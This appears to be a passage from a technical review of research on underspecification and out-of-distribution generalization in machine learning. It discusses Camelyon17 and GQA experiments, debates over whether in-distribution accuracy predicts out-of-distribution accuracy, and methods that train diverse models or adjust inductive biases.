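Teney and colleagues found that the classifiers that did best at the validation hospital were typically not the ones that did best at the test hospital, and they acknowledge that choosing a model without labelled target data "remains an issue". They suggest that a small amount of such data would be enough. In a few experiments, they set aside 1% of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, and found a 99.87% correlation between the models' accuracy on these images and their accuracy on the test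 set.

That result is plausible. With 1,000 independent images and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, which is small compared with the spread between classifiers but too large to separate classifiers with similar accuracy. The real uncertainty is probably greater because patches from the same slide resemble one another. The paper also does not test the obvious alternative of using several hundred labelled images from the new hospital to train a linear classifier on the same frozen features. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that a few labels can identify a good model, but not that this is the best use of them.

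Later work suggests that some choices may not need target labels. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) tested this on Camelyon17, using one model's predictions for the target hospital as substitute labels to choose when to stop training another. The average excess loss relative to an oracle's choice was 0.39, compared with 1.66 when validation on the training hospitals was used instead. However, choosing among stages of training is a different problem from choosing among classifiers built to disagree.

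### GQA: questions about photographs

For the third experiment, which they moved to an appendix in the conference version, Teney and colleagues used GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Models trained to answer such questions often learn shortcuts, such as guessing from the wording of the question. The team again trained small classifiers on frozen image features, at first only for yes/no questions.

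With three models, the best accuracy on the ordinary validation questions rose from 67.9% to 68.7%. GQA-OOD separates questions with common answers from those with rare ones, and accuracy on the rare ones rose more, from 66.5% to 72.5%. With 4, 8, 12 and 16 models, accuracy on the rare ones varied between 69.1% and 71.5% with no clear trend. The researchers give no error bars, so a few points of the gain could be noise. But all five collections of models beat both standard ones, the better of which scored 67.3%.

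To see whether the models used different evidence, the researchers calculated how much each region of a photograph contributed to the answer, then compared the rankings of regions between models. The rank correlation fell from 0.68 with standard training to 0.59 with the constraints. The overlap was still considerable, but the drop is interesting because the constraints acted on features pooled over the whole photograph, without reference to location. In one example, the question is whether the man to the right of a hammer is wearing glasses. He isn't, but three models that relied on different regions all answered yes, so agreement between such models does not guarantee that they are right.

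The results did not carry over to the full dataset, which includes questions with other kinds of answer. The researchers tried four variants with three models each. The best model's score on ordinary questions was about 1 point higher than with standard training, but accuracy on rare answers fell in every variant, from 35.6% to between 33.8% and 35.2%. The paper describes these models as relying on different image features, but its measure gives little support for that. The overlap between regions was already low with standard training, at 0.14, and only one of the four variants reduced it.

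Standard training does ignore some usable features. The collages contain such features by design, and Camelyon17 provides good evidence of them in real images, but the evidence from GQA is weak. In all three experiments, the researchers used labels from the evaluation data to identify the best model. They mention other options, such as asking an expert to inspect the features each model uses, but they do not test whether an expert would choose correctly.

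## Choosing among the models: disputes and further work, 2022 to 2026

In the ECCV paper, Teney and colleagues drew three implications from underspecification. First, ERM cannot guarantee OOD generalization, because it constrains a model only on data like the training set. Second, ID accuracy is not a reliable guide to OOD accuracy, because models with the same ID accuracy can differ in OOD accuracy. Third, a high OOD score does not prove that a model is reliable, because the score may be accidental. For example, a tumour detector that works at one new hospital may depend on a hidden assumption that fails at another.

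The warning about accidental success also applies to the paper's own best models, since an oracle chose each of them for its score on one test set.

Someone who accepts these implications needs outside information to choose a model, and Teney and colleagues list several kinds. The simplest is a small labelled OOD validation set. On Camelyon17, 1% of the test hospital's images was enough. Experts could instead use interpretability tools to inspect the features each model relies on, and task-specific heuristics could automate part of the choice. People could also annotate the data with the image regions they attend to or the reasons for their answers, and the user could then look for a model that relies on similar evidence.

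A validation set identifies a good model only for distribution shifts like the one it contains. Expert inspection needs no OOD labels, but the expert has to recognize what the model is using. This is easy if a bird classifier responds to leaves, but much harder if a tumour classifier weights 1,024 unnamed features.

### The case for trusting in-distribution accuracy

This effort would be unnecessary if the model with the best ID accuracy usually had the best OOD accuracy too. Teney and colleagues cite two works that suggest it does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared algorithms on seven datasets and found that ERM, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all of them. In *Accuracy on the Line*, John Miller and colleagues found that ID and OOD accuracy rise together across many models and benchmarks.

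The relationship is close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the matching point on a bell curve. On this scale, 84% is one unit above 50%, and 97.7% is two. Miller and colleagues suggested that developers could therefore simplify their work by focusing on a single metric.

In a large 2022 study with more mixed results, Florian Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image models on one dataset after another, varying the architecture and data augmentation. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, describe four patterns in the results. On some datasets, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. On others, models with nearly equal ID accuracy differed widely in OOD accuracy, every model did badly OOD, or there was no clear trend. Wenzel and colleagues never saw a trade-off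 in which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and they advised practitioners who want robust models to concentrate on reducing ID error.

Much of this evidence is compatible with underspecification, because the ECCV paper's definition compares only models with low ID error. OOD accuracy could rise steadily as ID accuracy goes from 60% to 95%, and the models at 95% could still differ greatly. ID accuracy would then be useful for rejecting poor models but not for choosing among good ones. Teney and colleagues allow that ID validation may work as a heuristic, because real data have some structure that helps it, but they say that its limits are not yet understood.

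### Evidence of a trade-off

An inverse correlation would be a more serious problem, because choosing the model with the highest ID score would then mean choosing a worse one. Teney, Oh and colleagues looked for one on Camelyon17 in a NeurIPS 2023 study. As in the ECCV paper, they froze the WILDS team's ten networks and retrained only the last layer. Ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data gave 1,000 standard classifiers. They then repeated every run with the 2021 gradient penalty, training 24 classifiers at a time, which gave 24,000 more.

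For nearly all of the ten networks, the standard classifiers with slightly higher ID accuracy did slightly worse at the test hospital. The differences in ID accuracy were small, and some of the trends are visible only in enlarged plots. The classifiers trained with the penalty covered a much wider range, and their OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, although this pattern was not clear for every network.

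Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they sampled too narrow a range of models. To show this, they kept only the standard classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The inverse trends disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. Using many architectures does not necessarily solve the problem, since different architectures can share the same biases. Some studies also discard every model whose ID accuracy is below the maximum, so they miss any discarded model that was better OOD.

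The demonstration convincingly shows how a study could miss a trade-off, but it is weaker evidence of how often trade-offs arise in ordinary practice. The researchers chose the number of classifiers and the strength of the penalty because they gave a wide range of ID accuracies, and a practitioner would have no reason to train many of the resulting models.

They also show that a trade-off can arise in linear regression. A simplified version has a stable feature x and a spurious feature s that is a noisy copy of the target y:

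y = x + n

s = y + αe

Here n and e are independent noise with variance 1, and α differs between ID and OOD data. Suppose a model predicts (1 − w)x + ws, so w measures its reliance on the spurious feature. Its mean squared error is (1 − w)² + w²α². The table uses invented values, with α² = 0.25 for ID data.

| Reliance on the spurious feature, w | ID error | OOD error, mild shift (α² = 0.36) | OOD error, severe shift (α² = 9) |
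|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 5.80 |

ERM would select w = 0.8, which minimizes ID error. Under the mild shift, this is also the best of the four models, and ID and OOD performance improve together. Under the severe shift, a little reliance on s improves both, but more improves only ID performance, so OOD performance rises and then falls, as it did on Camelyon17. This setup departs from covariate shift, the researchers' usual definition of OOD data, because changing α changes the best prediction for a given x and s.

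The researchers studied five more datasets, using standard training and well-known variants of it but not the gradient penalty. They report inverse patterns "to different extent" on four of them.

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts from different periods | Assign each to one of 172 categories | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Classify birds on backgrounds that mislead at test time | Inverse correlation |
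| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
| Yearbook portraits from different periods | Classify as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records from different periods | Predict readmission | Mostly positive |

The count of four is therefore generous. Two datasets show a clear trade-off, and one of those, Waterbirds, is a synthetic dataset whose makers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the researchers measured OOD performance as accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Worst-group accuracy can fall while average accuracy rises even if the data do not change, so part of the trade-off may come from the metric. The research abstracts are the best evidence, because the shift is natural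 and the trade-off appears within single training runs as well as between methods.

Teney and colleagues call the cause of an inverse correlation "misspecification", to distinguish it from underspecification. It resembles what D'Amour and colleagues had called a structural conflict, in which the model with the lowest ID error has to use the wrong feature. The study therefore supports the ECCV paper's warning about ID validation, but partly because of a different problem. Misspecification makes ID accuracy misleading, rather than just uninformative among good models, as it would be under underspecification alone.

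The trade-off is also not a fixed property of a dataset. The researchers note that the best methods on Camelyon17 use additional knowledge about the task and achieve higher ID and OOD accuracy than any model in their own experiments. They also say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are.

### When the correlation holds

The answer seems to depend heavily on the choice of test data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which a distribution shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. When those conditions hold, the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy disappears. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still show the correlation, so they conclude that most are unsuitable for testing robustness to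 spurious features.

That finding partly supports both sides. Miller and colleagues were right that the correlation is common in the benchmarks people use. But a benchmark on which spurious features do no harm cannot show that they are harmless elsewhere. The audit also cannot settle whether real deployments look more like the typical benchmark or like the few datasets that passed.

A positive correlation over a whole test set can also hide negative correlations within parts of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched for subsets of the OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The correlation across models was 0.86 on a set of 71,433 chest X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them.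 The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below contained about 75% of the X-rays, 25–40% of the images for the two Camelyon17 hospitals, and 6% of the images in PACS.

The researchers selected these subsets by optimizing for a negative correlation, so the subsets do not show what a random group of patients would experience. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The result still seems to be more than an artefact of the search, because the researchers tested each subset on models that they had not used to select it. The examples that models most often got wrong also showed only a weak correlation, so difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. However, the correlation does not measure how much accuracy the better ID models lose. If three-quarters of the X-rays have a negative correlation and the total is strongly positive, accuracy on the remaining quarter must rise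 enough to outweigh the losses. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different examples, but in the conference abstract they write more cautiously that it "can be".

Noise in the data can also reverse the correlation. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on OOD error for a linear classifier and gave conditions on the noise and on irrelevant "nuisance" features under which that error is large. They showed the reversal on synthetic and real datasets. This is a practical concern because noisy data are common, unlike the swapped backgrounds of Waterbirds.

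A more recent result is consistent with these findings but is weak evidence for them. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers shifts in the link between source and label in data from several sources. Across five seeds, ID and OOD worst-group accuracy did not correlate strongly. With only five runs, however, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

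### Training models to disagree

If users cannot choose a model by its ID accuracy, they need a good set of candidates, and there are other ways to produce one. In early 2022, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn) and *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini and colleagues) proposed using unlabelled OOD data directly. According to Teney and colleagues, each method trains a pair of models that fit the labelled data and disagree as much as possible in their OOD predictions.

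Training models to disagree targets the behaviour that matters to the user, whereas the independence constraint does not guarantee different predictions far from the training examples. Training for disagreement is also closer to the ECCV paper's definition of underspecification, which at most two binary classifiers can satisfy at once.

Teney and colleagues object that two models are too few. The collages contain four useful features, and the team's experiments on real images suggested that those images contain many more than two. The objection is reasonable, but the team did not report running either method on the collages.

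Another difficulty is that maximizing disagreement favours a model that mostly inverts the first model's predictions over one that has learned a clean new feature. This is an inference from the objective, not a published result. Suppose the first model reads only the handwritten digit, and the four tiles in the unlabelled collages vary independently. A second model that reads only the house number disagrees with the first on half of the collages. A model that gives the right answer when all four tiles match, and the opposite of the digit otherwise, disagrees on seven-eighths of them. It also fits the training data perfectly, but it is right only 62.5% of the time when the house number determines the label. Simplicity bias might prevent a model from learning this rule in practice, and an objective that required only statistically independent predictions would avoid the problem.

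Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, compared several kinds of diversity in one experiment. Teney and Abbasnejad are co-authors, so the test is not independent. The study covers test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps adjusting to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. A common approach is to minimize the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes them more confident. The researchers update only the network's normalization layers, which rescale signals between other layers.

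They first ran an existing method, DeYO, with five seeds on images with a strong zoom blur, adapting to one image at a time. The final entropy was nearly the same in every run, at 0.245 plus or minus 0.003, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Entropy didn't help in choosing between the runs, since the run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, at 34.6%. Zoom blur was an extreme case for this model, a vision transformer. For the other 14 kinds of corruption, the standard deviation across seeds was at most 1.7 points. The result also extends the idea of underspecification from models trained for accuracy on the old data to models adapted for confidence on the new data.

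Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalization layers at once, push the copies apart, and average their predictions. For the vision transformer, average accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeYO, one adapted model | 60.57% |
| Several copies, with no diversity penalty | 62.17% |
| Several copies with different input gradients | 63.14% |
| Several copies with different predictions | 63.36% |

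More than half of the gain came from simply having several copies. The gradient penalty, which uses the dot product from 2021, did about as well as the penalty that encourages different predictions, so this comparison gives little reason to prefer either.

Averaging also avoids the selection problem, but only if the copies make different mistakes. On the collages, where most models relied on the digit, Teney and colleagues had found that ordinary ensembles failed completely.

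### Building in the right preference

In other recent work, Teney tries to change what a network tends to learn, so that users have less need to choose among finished models. In the 2025 study of simplicity bias, Teney and colleagues trained networks on collages of two tiles, a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. With the standard activation function, the network relied on the digit, as usual. The researchers then learned two new activation functions, one for each tile, and each shifted the network towards its tile. But accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous data, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler tile.

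This method still needs outside information, but at an earlier stage. To learn an activation function that favours photographs, the researchers needed a labelled validation set in which only the photograph predicted the label.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, extended the approach to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They replaced some of the transformer's fixed nonlinear functions with learned ones, froze these, and trained new models from scratch. On simple algorithmic tasks such as addition, the new designs learned faster, in some cases two to three times faster, and varied less between random seeds. Few of the benefits carried over to other tasks, where many of the designs did worse than a standard transformer. For English text and computer code, the gains were small but transferred well between datasets.

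The researchers read the large variation between seeds on some algorithmic tasks as a sign that these tasks are underspecified. This stretches the term, because most of the tasks used test data from the same distribution as the training data, so an ordinary validation set would reveal which runs had failed. Their other suggestion, a poor match between the architecture and the task, explains the variation without underspecification.

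One experiment does involve OOD data. On a sequence-copying task, the researchers trained the network's weights on sequences of up to 10 items and its nonlinear functions on sequences of up to 15, then tested it on sequences of 16 to 20. Accuracy on the longer sequences improved but remained imperfect. Here too, the preference for rules that work on longer sequences came from longer examples.

### Can scale supply the missing knowledge?

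Teney and colleagues wrote in the ECCV paper that robust models often need task-specific knowledge that cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen similarly objects to the assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

The claim is true by definition when the correlation is perfect. If every bird in the training distribution appears in front of greenery, more photographs from it will not help a model recognize a bird in a street. Real correlations are rarely perfect. If one bird in a thousand appears in a street, a collection with ten thousand birds contains about ten counterexamples, and one with ten million contains about ten thousand. A model that relies on the background makes errors on these counterexamples, and ERM can reduce those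 errors. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that more data can cover more situations, but point out that the coverage stays uneven, so models may still perform badly on rare groups. Sanyal and colleagues found that larger datasets did not remove the inverse correlation caused by noise, and could make it worse.

The variety of the data matters more than the amount. Teney and colleagues cite research that attributes the robustness of CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images, to the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity. This supports the literal claim but makes it matter less in practice, because developers who scale up usually add new sources as well as more of the same, and those sources can contain the missing knowledge. A model trained on captioned images of birds in many settings may not need an expert to specify that the background is irrelevant.

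The evidence about architectures is thinner. In the 2025 study, Teney and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a wider network has more capacity but the same inductive biases, which suggests that size alone would not change which feature a network tends to learn. But the experiments behind these arguments mostly used small networks or small classifiers on frozen features. In the 2026 paper on transformers, Teney and colleagues describe their own experiments as tiny compared with the leading language models and accept that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data. They argue that better inductive biases would still matter because they reduce the number of examples a model needs. This claim about efficiency is more modest than the 2022 claim that scale cannot supply the knowledge at all.
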